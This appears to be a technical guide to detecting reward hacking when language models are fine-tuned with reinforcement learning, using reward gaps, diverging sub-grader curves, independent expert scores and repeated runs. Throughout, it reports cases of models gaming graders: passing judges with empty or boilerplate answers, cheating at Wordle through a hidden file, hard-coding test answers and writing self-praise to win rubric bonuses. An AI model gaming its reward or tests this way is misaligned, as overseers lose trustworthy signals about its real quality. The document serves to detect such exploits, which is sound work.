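A model that is learning the intended task tends to improve on easy prompts first, while an exploit that works on every prompt may raise reward on hard prompts just as early. A shrinking reward gap between easy and hard prompts might therefore be a sign of exploitation.

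Take an invented example with two prompts, one that the model initially passes 80% of the time and one that it passes 20% of the time. A share h of its answers then adopts an exploit that always passes, while the rest succeed as often as before. On each prompt,

reward = h + (1 − h) × original success rate

The table compares this with an honest model that reaches 95% on the easy prompt and 45% on the hard one.

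| Stage | Easy | Hard | Mean | Variance within groups | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| Honest learning | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.148 | 0.063 |
| Exploit in 40% of answers | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.178 | 0.032 |
| Exploit in 90% of answers | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.001 |

At a mean of 0.70, the gap between the prompts is 0.50 for the honest model and 0.36 for the exploiting one. The exploit shrinks the original gap of 0.60 in proportion to 1 − h, so the gap is only 0.06 when 90% of answers contain the exploit.

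Some evidence supports both halves of the idea. Verma describes easy prompts reaching the point where every sample is right, while every sample on hard prompts stays wrong. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their multiplication runs when the steps in difficulty were large. As for exploits, Zhao and colleagues found that two large open models, used as judges, wrongly accepted the response "Thought process:" 60–90% of the time on each of their five benchmarks, which ranged from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad problems.

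Acceptance rates varied more for other combinations of judge and text. General-Verifier, a specialised checking model, accepted a single blank space as the answer to 27% of general questions and 67% of problems from the MATH dataset. These datasets differ in subject as well as difficulty, but the result shows that even an exploit that ignores the question can earn very different rewards on different prompts.

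Some exploits also take effort to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on the word game Wordle, with the solution hidden in a file that was harder to find at each level. The models cheated less often as the difficulty rose, and two cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the others. If such loopholes were harder to find on some prompts than on others, an exploit could widen the gaps in reward.

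Attempts to cheat can also fail. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found just three cases in which Claude hard-coded the answers to only a few tests and failed even the visible tests. Such failures could keep rewards uneven early in a run, but training would discourage attempts that earn nothing.

The *SimHack* runs suggest that a hack could spread only on hard prompts, where it has fewer correct answers to compete with. Reward on hard prompts could then overtake reward on easy ones, which would be more suspicious than a narrowing gap.

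Genuine learning can also close the gap. In the invented example, a model that learned to solve the prompts 98% and 92% of the time would match the last row exactly. Sun and colleagues' model went from solving none of its factory puzzles to nearly all of them. Memorised answers can have the same effect on training prompts, so the comparison should use validation prompts. Doing so also avoids distortion from dynamic sampling.

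Even then, the customer doesn't know how large the gap would have been without an exploit, and the gap itself is hard to measure with small samples. With ten easy and ten hard validation prompts and one answer to each, its standard error is between 0.17 and 0.19, larger than the 0.14 difference between the honest model and the one that exploits the grader in 40% of its answers. With 250 prompts of each kind, the standard error falls below 0.04.

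Nearly equal rewards across all difficulty levels are therefore only moderate evidence of exploitation. They are more suspicious when they are close to 1, because the highest reward a model can earn without exploiting the grader is often lower on hard prompts. A persistent gap between easy and hard prompts doesn't rule out an exploit. The comparison is most useful for choosing which samples to read, starting with groups in which every sample passes a prompt that the untrained model almost always failed. Reflection AI does a version of this, using language models to check whether suspicious passing solutions exploited gaps in the tests.

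## Sub-scores that move apart in a weighted multi-grader

The model trains only on a multi-grader's total score, so the total can rise while a sub-score falls. OpenAI provides a separate curve for each sub-grader, which can reveal this.

OpenAI's security-policy example uses the formula `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation`. A string check grades the verdict (`compliant`), and GPT-4o grades the explanation. Suppose the validation averages change as follows (the numbers are invented).

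| Score | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| `compliant` | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| `explanation` | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total reward | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The reward rises by 0.16 although the model now gets more verdicts wrong. With equal weights, the verdict score could fall as far as 0.20 before the gain disappeared. The fall to 0.52 would also be easy to miss. On 20 validation answers it means one or two fewer correct verdicts, which could easily be chance, whereas on 1,000 answers it would be about 3.6 standard errors.

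The final averages also imply that explanations accompanying a wrong verdict scored at least 0.79 on average. Even if every answer with a right verdict had a perfect explanation, those answers would contribute only 0.52 to the explanation average. The other 0.38 has to come from the 48% with a wrong verdict, and 0.38 / 0.48 is 0.79. OpenAI's rubric describes an explanation worth 0.75 as mostly correct.

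GPT-4o can give a high explanation score to an answer with the wrong verdict because OpenAI's template shows it the policy, the reference explanation and the model's explanation, but not the verdict. The model may have learned to write explanations that score well whatever the verdict. The labels could also be debatable. One training question is about recent security audits, which the policy doesn't mention, and the reference verdict is "needs review". A model could give the same explanation and answer "no". The logged answers with a wrong verdict and a high explanation score are therefore the ones to read first.

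### Which sub-score the update follows

The weights only partly determine how strongly each score affects training. An example with four answers to one policy question gives their GRPO advantages for two pairs of weights, where the first weight in each pair applies to the verdict.

| Answer | Verdict | Explanation | Advantage at 0.5 and 0.5 | Advantage at 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | +1.18 | −0.45 |
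| B | 0 | 1.00 | +0.51 | +1.34 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | −0.17 | +0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | −1.52 | −1.34 |

With equal weights, training reinforces the right verdict most, but it also reinforces answer B, which is wrong. If the explanation gets more weight, training makes the only right verdict less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage because of the other parts of its reward.

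If answer A also had the wrong verdict, only the explanation score would vary within the group. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel that score's weight, so the advantages would be −0.96, +1.35, +0.58 and −0.96 for both choices of weights. The explanation score alone would determine the group's update, even with a weight of 0.01.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a formula for this influence in large groups. For scores that are uncorrelated within the group, and with the weights written out, it becomes

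correlation of a score with the advantage = weight × standard deviation of the score / standard deviation of the total reward

Suppose the verdict and explanation scores are uncorrelated and equally weighted, and the explanation score has a standard deviation of 0.3 within groups. On a question where the model gets the verdict right half the time, the verdict score has a correlation of 0.86 with the total reward, and the explanation score 0.51. On a question where it is right 98% of the time, or only 2%, the correlations are 0.42 for the verdict and 0.91 for the explanation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains that when scores are correlated, their covariances also enter the total variance. A score can then gain influence from the others it moves with.

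An average can hide this loss of influence. An average verdict score of 0.60 has no effect on training if the model always gets the same 60% of the questions right.

How easily the model can raise each score also matters. A habit such as writing less works on every prompt, but getting more answers right may take something different on each one. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during those steps, then recovered.

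Liu and colleagues then tried lower weights for length on a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers to AIME problems, which clearly rose only at 0.25. With GRPO, this may be partly because the weights cancel. But that can't fully explain it, because the result was similar with their own method, in which the weights don't cancel in this way.

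### A search agent whose reward rose as its accuracy fell

Verma describes a real run in which the total reward was misleading. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions using a search tool, and its reward had five parts.

| Part | Effect on reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | adds 0 to 1 | word overlap between the answer and the reference |
| Grounding | adds | overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages |
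| Cost | subtracts | number of tool calls and turns |
| Redundancy | subtracts | similar or repeated queries |
| Action penalty | subtracts | malformed tool calls |

Verma added F1 at full weight to the other four, each multiplied by its own weight. An answer could therefore earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties without being right. Verma's table of the run gives this sequence:

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other signs |
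|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | grounding improving |
| 1000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1302 | collapsed | poor | answers ran into the length limit |
| 1416 | collapsed again | poor | after Verma had doubled the limit |

The accompanying text places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1302, but the table shows that the split had happened by step 1000 and that the reward collapsed at step 1302. A customer watching the total reward would have had no warning for at least 300 steps. The second collapse suggests that the length limit was not the root cause, and Verma blames the structure of the reward.

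The text also describes an agent that searched a lot, while the table gives about one query per question. One query makes sense under this reward, because it keeps the cost and redundancy penalties low and still provides a passage to overlap with. The low query count also suggests that some of the lost accuracy was a real trade-off, since some questions need two or more searches and the reward penalized each one. In that case, the cost penalty measured what Verma intended but was too large.

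The size of the accuracy loss is less certain than the table suggests. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. If the results in the table also used about 36 questions for each of the six datasets, the 6.9-point drop would be about 1.7 standard errors. With the 500 questions per dataset that Verma later adopted, it would be about six standard errors.

### Rewarding behaviour only when the answer is right

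Verma's remedy was to multiply the four behavioural terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

gate = F1 × 1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

reward = F1 + gate × (grounding reward − penalties)

The fraction in the first line is the sigmoid of F1. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose grounding has a weight of 0.5 and there are no penalties. Under the simple sum, an answer with an F1 of 0.4 and grounding of 0.9 would score 0.85, while an ungrounded answer with an F1 of 0.8 would score 0.8. With the gate, the first answer scores only 0.51, so the more accurate answer scores higher.

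Most of the gate's effect comes from multiplying by F1, because the sigmoid only rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. F1 alone would make a similar gate. The gate also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so the model isn't penalised for repeated searches on a question it can't answer. If F1 is near zero almost everywhere, the behavioural terms have almost no effect. In that case, Verma recommends partial credit, easier tasks or training on worked examples first.

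Verma tested the design by changing or removing parts of it, but some of those runs never finished.

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 only | collapsed, with excessive tool calls; stopped near step 600 |
| Simple sum, no gate | survived, but did worse and declined |
| Fixed gate weight | worst of the structural changes, by Verma's account |
| No Clip-Cov, a method for controlling entropy | survived, with erratic accuracy |
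| No grounding reward | ran out of memory near step 618 |
| No cost penalty | paused near step 250 |
| No redundancy penalty | still queued |

The run without a gate performed worse but did not collapse, so the missing gate can't fully explain the collapse at step 1302. Verma accordingly credits the gate with improving learning rather than with preventing collapse. The F1-only run collapsed even though it had no sub-scores that could diverge, which is a reason not to drop every secondary score.

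Liu and colleagues provide independent evidence for the same idea. When they awarded the length point only to correct answers, correctness dipped only slightly at the start of training. This change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy after GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. The untrained model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers too long, so even the conditional reward shortened answers but reduced accuracy somewhat.

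OpenAI allows multiplication in multi-graders, so the security-policy grader could use `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * compliant * explanation`, which gives a wrong verdict a score of zero. Verma's gate would be `f1 / (1 + exp(0 - f1))`.

Such a formula makes the trade less rewarding but still possible. If explanations are equally good for right and wrong verdicts, the reward in the opening example still rises, from 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 to 0.52 × 0.95 = 0.49. The gain would disappear once the verdict score fell to about 0.47, compared with 0.20 under the original formula, so the customer still needs the separate curves.

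### Normalising each score separately

Another remedy changes the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues' GDPO normalises each score within the group before adding the scores up, then rescales the sums across the batch. In a group of two answers with two pass/fail scores, if one answer fails both checks, GRPO gives the other an advantage of +1 whether it passes one check or both. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives it +1 for passing one check and +2 for passing both.

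The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tool calling. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3, and the format score was 0 or 1. Each result below is an average over five runs, except the untrained model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

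In the third row, correctness improved while the model did not learn the format at all. The difference in scale is a likely reason. Without the division, a gain of one format point counts for only a sixth of the full correctness range, even in groups where nothing else varies. A customer who saw those two curves might suspect an exploit in the correctness grader rather than a format score that had lost its influence.

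Ichihara and colleagues used a similar method for translation into easy-to-read Japanese. They rewarded three models of about three billion parameters each for readability and translation quality. With ordinary GRPO, readability rose and translation quality fell in all three. GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements were not part of the reward, then compared each trained model's translations with the original model's.

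| Model | Translation quality | Readability | Preference for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 to 0.62 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Qwen | 0.67 to 0.65 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Llama | 0.65 to 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.90 | 35.6% |

The quality scores fell by similar amounts for Sarashina and Llama, but the judge preferred Sarashina's translations from after training and Llama's from before it. Sarashina's easier text may have been worth a small loss of accuracy. Llama began to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs, a simple English paraphrase, scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for translation quality. A fall of less than 0.1 on that scale can therefore mean complete failure. A customer can score a few deliberately bad answers to see how far each score falls when the output is useless.

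With separate normalisation, the judge preferred the trained model in 69% to 89% of comparisons. But separate normalisation doesn't repair a flawed grader, because the flawed score still influences training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that it still weights the rewards implicitly and doesn't resolve conflicts between them.

Verma tried another method with the same acronym, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, on the search agent. None of its four versions beat the gated total. Verma argues that the separate signals partly cancelled because the scores were correlated, since an agent that searches well tends to have both better grounding and higher costs. One version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the evidence against the method is weaker than the clean negative result Verma describes.

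Normalising scores separately can also exaggerate trivial differences. If 15 answers in a group of 16 have the right format, the other one gets a format advantage of −3.87, even if the model has nearly mastered the format. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces each score's weight as its average approaches the maximum. In the simplest version, the weight is multiplied by the average's distance from the maximum. An average format score of 0.95 would then give a multiplier of 0.05, and an average correctness score of 0.30 would give 0.70, a ratio of 1 to 14.

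Wang and colleagues' method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, with one training run per configuration. They acknowledge that the model may be unable to close the remaining distance. A grader that rejects many correct answers would keep a high weight even if the model had nothing left to learn.

### Divergence without exploitation

The curves can follow three broad patterns, and each has innocent explanations.

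| Pattern | Without exploitation | With exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| One score rises, another stays flat | format learned first, little room left to rise, an overly strict grader | the rising score has a flaw |
| One score rises, another falls | a real trade-off, noise | the rising score has a flaw, and using it costs quality elsewhere |
| All scores rise | real learning | all the graders share a flaw, or one has a flaw while the model honestly improves on the rest |

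Early in training, the format score often rises while accuracy stays flat. Verma describes a failure in which the format score climbs to 1 while accuracy remains near zero, because the model can already write a number in a box but can't yet solve the problem. A wrong answer in the right format still meets the format criterion, so the format grader isn't necessarily flawed. Accuracy may rise later, as it did somewhat in Du and colleagues' longer run.

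If accuracy stays flat long after the format score has reached 1, the groups probably contain no correct answers to reinforce. Verma's remedy is again to reward format only when the answer is correct, although that would also remove the early signal.

Sub-scores also differ in how far they can rise. An increase from 0.50 to 0.90 and one from 0.95 to 0.99 both close 80% of the distance to the maximum of 1, although the first looks much larger on a plot. Plotting the share of the distance closed makes the two comparable, as long as a perfect answer would score 1.

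An overly strict grader can keep one sub-score low even when the model's output is correct. OpenAI's example for tool calls gives half the reward for the right function name and half for an exact match on the arguments. OpenAI warns that the exact match may reject `1` where the reference has `1.0`. The name score could then reach 1 while the argument score stalled well below it.

When one score falls as another rises, a real trade-off is more plausible if the two goals conflict, as length and correctness did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Correctness dipped only temporarily with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. A fall that lasts after the easy score has reached its maximum is harder to explain as a temporary adjustment. A right verdict and a good explanation are less likely to conflict, so the opening example is more suspicious than the length case.

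Noise can make sub-scores diverge in two ways. On a small validation set, each sub-score fluctuates by chance, just as the total does. Noise in the reward also weakens the influence of the other scores on training. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a simple task with 50 possible actions and three scores, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy scores. A flat accuracy curve may therefore result from a noisy judge elsewhere in the multi-grader. The customer can check for this by grading the same answers several times.

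### Flaws that leave the curves together

Plotting each score separately helps reveal grader exploitation only if the flaw affects some scores more than others. Suppose one judge marks both accuracy and clarity, and a confident opening phrase raises both marks. Accuracy might rise from 0.60 to 0.95 and clarity from 0.50 to 0.92, just as they could if the model had improved. Scores also have less room to diverge when the overall reward is near its maximum. If ten equally weighted scores average 0.98, none can be below 0.80.

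Evidence of this comes from training with rubrics, in which a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to separate benchmark questions. On the medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On the training rubrics, the reward averaged 98% between steps 400 and 600.

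Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They then compared each criterion's pass rate in these runs with its pass rate in the ordinary run. The training judge's pass rates differed by at most 1.3 points, while the stronger judge's differed by up to 7.3 points on the science questions. The training judge's sub-scores thus hid most of the difference in quality. The largest improvements were in criteria that required substantial content, such as comparing findings or considering a patient's context.

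Another run gave more weight to the criteria on which answers in a group differed most. It scored 27.0% with the stronger judge late in training, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. Scores on a criterion can vary within a group because some answers are better or because some have begun to exploit it, and the extra weight speeds up both improvement and exploitation. The 1.2-point difference is only weak support for that explanation, since there was just one run of each kind.

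In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used three stronger models to check whether the criteria newly credited by the training judge deserved credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three stronger judges rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

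The undeserved credits went to three groups of answers, similar in size: those that met only part of a criterion, those that left the required point unstated, and those that were merely on the right topic. This mix hardly changed during training, even as the total number of errors grew, so sorting the credits by type of error would not have shown any one exploit taking over.

A more accurate judge doesn't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues divided the criteria into those that reward something for being present and those that check for errors or unwanted content.

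| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Something is absent or verified as correct | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

A customer with these two curves would see one score rise and another stay almost flat. The total reward would give no warning because, after weighting, the gain in the first score adds about 13 points and the loss in the second subtracts about 0.2. Even if the second score had dropped to zero, the reward would have risen by about 9 points.

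The answers changed much more than a two-point fall suggests. In the medical run with the more accurate judge, the stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

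Sub-graders of different kinds are less likely to share a flaw. In OpenAI's example, a string check grades the verdict and GPT-4o grades the explanation, so wording that exploits GPT-4o can't directly raise the verdict score. If GPT-4o graded both parts in a single call, one persuasive phrase could raise both curves.

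## Measurements that separate exploitation from fast learning

A flaw that raises every sub-score does not show in the reward curves, because the curves all come from the same grader. The customer then needs a score from outside the grader or a second training run to compare with the first.

### What a validation set can detect

Training reward can overstate the model's true quality on new prompts for two reasons, which a simple sum separates:

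training reward − true quality = (training reward − validation reward) + (validation reward − true quality)

Training reward rises faster than validation reward when the model memorises its training prompts, and validation reward rises faster than true quality when the grader gives undeserved marks.

| Job | Validation reward | True quality | Training minus validation | Validation minus true quality |
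|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised its prompts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Exploits the grader | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

A customer with only the two reward curves would reject the memorising model and deploy the exploiting one, which is worse.

Many exploits hardly depend on the prompt, so they carry over to new prompts, as Su's formatting exploit did. OpenAI tells customers to inspect a model on representative prompts before deployment, since the model may have overfitted or learned to hack the grader.

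*Predictable GRPO* (2026) treats a lag between the two reward curves as a sign of reward hacking. It covers three models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and converts each reward curve into a measure of progress:

progress = (reward − starting reward) / (fitted final reward − starting reward)

In a healthy run, progress on held-out problems should match progress on training problems. But the same answer check scores both sets, so progress would also match if the model found an exploit that works on all problems. Converting reward to percentage progress can also hide memorisation. If training reward climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 while held-out reward climbs from 0.2 to 0.4 at the same relative speed, both reach 100% progress together. The measure also depends on a good estimate of the final reward. With groups of four answers, the fitted curves explained only about 55–69% of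 the variation in held-out reward, partly because the software recorded that reward only every 100 steps.

Some exploits do separate the training and validation reward curves. If a data error leaks the answers into the training prompts only, the model can learn to copy them, and validation reward will lag behind training reward. Exploitation is therefore possible whether or not validation reward lags.

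### Plotting the gap between two scores

The missing quantity is the gap between the grader's score and an independent score for the same answers. If *g* is the grader's score for an answer and *q* the independent score, both from 0 to 1, then for *n* answers

gap = average of (*g* − *q*)

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. The customer should set aside prompts that are not used in training, sample one answer per prompt at each checkpoint, and shuffle the answers so that the experts can't tell which checkpoint they came from.

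Here is an invented example with 150 prompts and pass/fail scores.

| Step | Grader accepts | Experts accept | Only grader accepts | Only experts accept | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 63 | 6 | 9 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.03 |
| 50 | 84 | 81 | 10 | 7 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| 100 | 108 | 87 | 27 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| 150 | 135 | 78 | 60 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.46 |

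At step 150, the grader accepts 60 answers that the experts reject and rejects three that they accept, so the gap is 57/150 = 0.38. The variance of the differences is 63/150 − 0.38² = 0.276, which makes *s* 0.525 and the interval 0.38 ± 0.084. The curve plots the gap against the training step, with a bar for each interval. Plotting the two scores underneath shows whether a wider gap comes from a rising reward, falling quality or both.

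The gap gives an earlier warning than the experts' score alone. At step 100, the interval for the gap excludes zero while the experts' score is still rising. Even the score's later fall from 87 to 78 accepted answers is only about one standard error if we treat the two samples as independent.

The change since step 0 matters more than the level, because the grader may have been lenient from the start. The grader's error rates make this more precise. With *a* and *f* again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts, and *c* for the share of answers that are right,

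gap = (1 − *c*)*f* − *c*(1 − *a*)

If the error rates stay fixed, the gap falls as the model gets more answers right. At *a* = 0.92 and *f* = 0.05, it falls from 0.05 when every answer is wrong to −0.08 when every answer is right. If reward and gap rise together, at least one error rate must have changed. Better phrasing of right answers can raise *a*, but that alone can't raise the gap above *f*. In the example, the gap of 0.38 is far above the starting *f* of 0.07 (6/87). By step 150, the grader accepts 60 of the 72 wrong answers.

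Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the checks were independent, a job with 20 checkpoints and no real gap would have a 64% chance of at least one 95% interval excluding zero. Requiring a gap at two consecutive checkpoints and confirming it on new prompts reduces that risk.

### Evidence that the scores separate

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this separation without paying for human labels at every step. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. Its judgements on pairs of answers served to train smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimised a language model against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the reference model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the reference score with

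R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). A larger β, which means that the proxy breaks down faster, brings the peak forward.

Noise in the proxy can widen the gap between its score and an independent reference score without making the reference score fall. If the proxy is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores one point higher is on average half a point better, so quality still rises with the score. Since the reference score in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell, such simple noise can't have been the whole cause. A falling reference score is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a widening gap.

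In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that trained two reward models, each on a different half of the same preference data, then used one of them as the training reward. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other's. Any bias common to both halves of the data would have affected both models, so this check could miss exploits that a separate panel of experts would catch. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that quality also rises and then falls under methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

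Recent experiments show the same separation with the kinds of grader customers use. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems with a loophole in the prompt. Reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps, but on problems without the loophole, the model's score peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

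Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a particular layout or praise of itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on the total and recorded the rubric score separately. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the total then kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

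The gap in these runs is 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus. Wang and colleagues defined onset as the point where the gap is at least 0.08 to 0.12 and the feature appears in at least 15–30% of top-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step, which ranged from 68 to 478 across the six runs. In the run that rewarded a layout, the choice of thresholds alone moved onset from step 301 to step 443, so the onset step of a gradual exploit is hard to interpret without the thresholds used.

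They also ran two benchmarks on the models trained on instruction-following data. IFBench checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |

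On IFBench, every exploiting model scored below the untrained one. Arena-Hard gives a very different ranking, with the self-praising model at the top.

### When the gap misleads

Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the models learned to exploit. A second judge with the same weakness hides the gap, because both scores rise together. More judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A uniform correlation of 0.44 between every pair of judges would be enough to produce that result. A different kind of check, such as running the code or asking an expert, is usually more useful than a third or fourth language model.

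Rewording a model's answers can also show whether its reward depends on style. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a grader that scored individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related stress test that compares how much a grader's score moves when the formatting changes and when the content is damaged. A grader that reacts more to formatting is easy to exploit. Neither test needs an independent score, but someone has to check that the rewording left the meaning intact.

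Errors in the independent score can also create a gap without any exploitation. Suppose experts mislabel 10% of answers at random. If half of the answers are right, the mistakes cancel and the measured quality is 0.50. If 90% are right, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Even with a perfect grader, the gap between reward and measured quality would therefore grow from zero to 0.08 as the model improves. Labelling more answers wouldn't remove this gap, since the extra labels would have the same error rate. Having two experts label some of the same answers would at least show how often they disagree.

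A narrow independent score causes similar problems. Exact matching may reject correct answers once a model starts writing them in full sentences, and a test of one product line is weak evidence about a support model that serves ten. Small tests are also noisy. Verma found that results from a 36-question evaluation changed order when it grew to 500 questions.

Changing the prompt template can make a good model look like an exploiter. Suppose a model earns 0.90 from the training grader with its usual prompt, but 0.58 on an independent benchmark that uses another prompt. If the training grader gives the benchmark answers 0.62, most of the 0.32 difference comes from the prompt, and the two scorers differ by only 0.04. Scoring the same answers with both scorers separates the two effects.

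Some tests change the prompt deliberately, as Deng, Huang and colleagues' did to remove the loophole. A customer who runs such a test should also give both versions of the prompt to the untrained model, to see how much the change alone affects the score.

### Repeated runs and repaired graders

A single run can't show whether a reward jump happened by chance. Repeating the run with a different random seed changes which answers the model samples. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten such runs against one judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and became stuck there within about 170 steps. At that rate, three repeats would all avoid collapse 12.5% of the time, compared with 82% at the rate of one in 16 that Su saw.

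If a single deviant run has high reward and experts reject most of its answers, the grader has a flaw that the model can reach, even if every other run was clean. That run wouldn't show how often this will happen, or that a setting that differed in it was responsible. If experts accept its answers, the run may have found a good method that the others missed. A run that differs only in timing is even weaker evidence, given how much onset varied between identical recipes in *SimHack*.

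Repeats also take a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues put the average time for one of their 4-billion-parameter *SimHack* runs at about 49 hours on an A100 data-centre chip, so ten repeats would take about 490. Customers of a hosted service may also be unable to set the seed or see the order of the training data, in which case a repeat can differ from the original for reasons other than chance.

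Repairing the grader allows a more direct test. Without any new training, the customer can use the repaired grader to rescore stored answers from before and after the jump. If the jump disappears, most of the extra reward came from the flaw. Training the same starting model again on the same data with the repaired grader then shows what it would have learned without the flaw.

Wang, Hao and colleagues' medical runs show why it helps to include a run without the exploitable bonus. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and the model that exploited a bonus for certain words scored 44.4, which looks like a small improvement. But training on the same data without the bonus gave 47.4, so the exploit seems to have lowered the score by about three points, although with only one run of each kind the difference could be due to chance. The model that learned self-praise scored 36.1, a much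 clearer loss.

Repairing the grader can also change how fast the model learns. A stricter grader may reject nearly every early answer and leave the model little to learn from, so the jump in reward never appears. If the independent score rose under the old grader but stays flat under the repaired one, the model was learning something useful from the old grader despite its flaw. Some flaws do little harm, like the weak tests in Zhang's comparison.

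### Distance from the starting model

For answers sampled from the trained model, the KL divergence is the average of

ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

Software often divides this by the number of tokens. OpenAI's documented metrics don't include it, and a customer can't calculate it from the text of the answers alone.

An exploit may barely increase the KL divergence from the starting model. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of the starting model's answers, making it universal while changing nothing else produces a divergence of only ln(1/*p*) per answer. For a phrase that starts in 1% of answers, that is 4.6, or less than 0.01 per token in a 500-token answer. For one that starts in half of the answers, it is 0.69. A harmless change of style can produce a much larger divergence. If the model used to choose evenly between two synonyms at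 100 places in an answer and now always picks the same one, the divergence is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.

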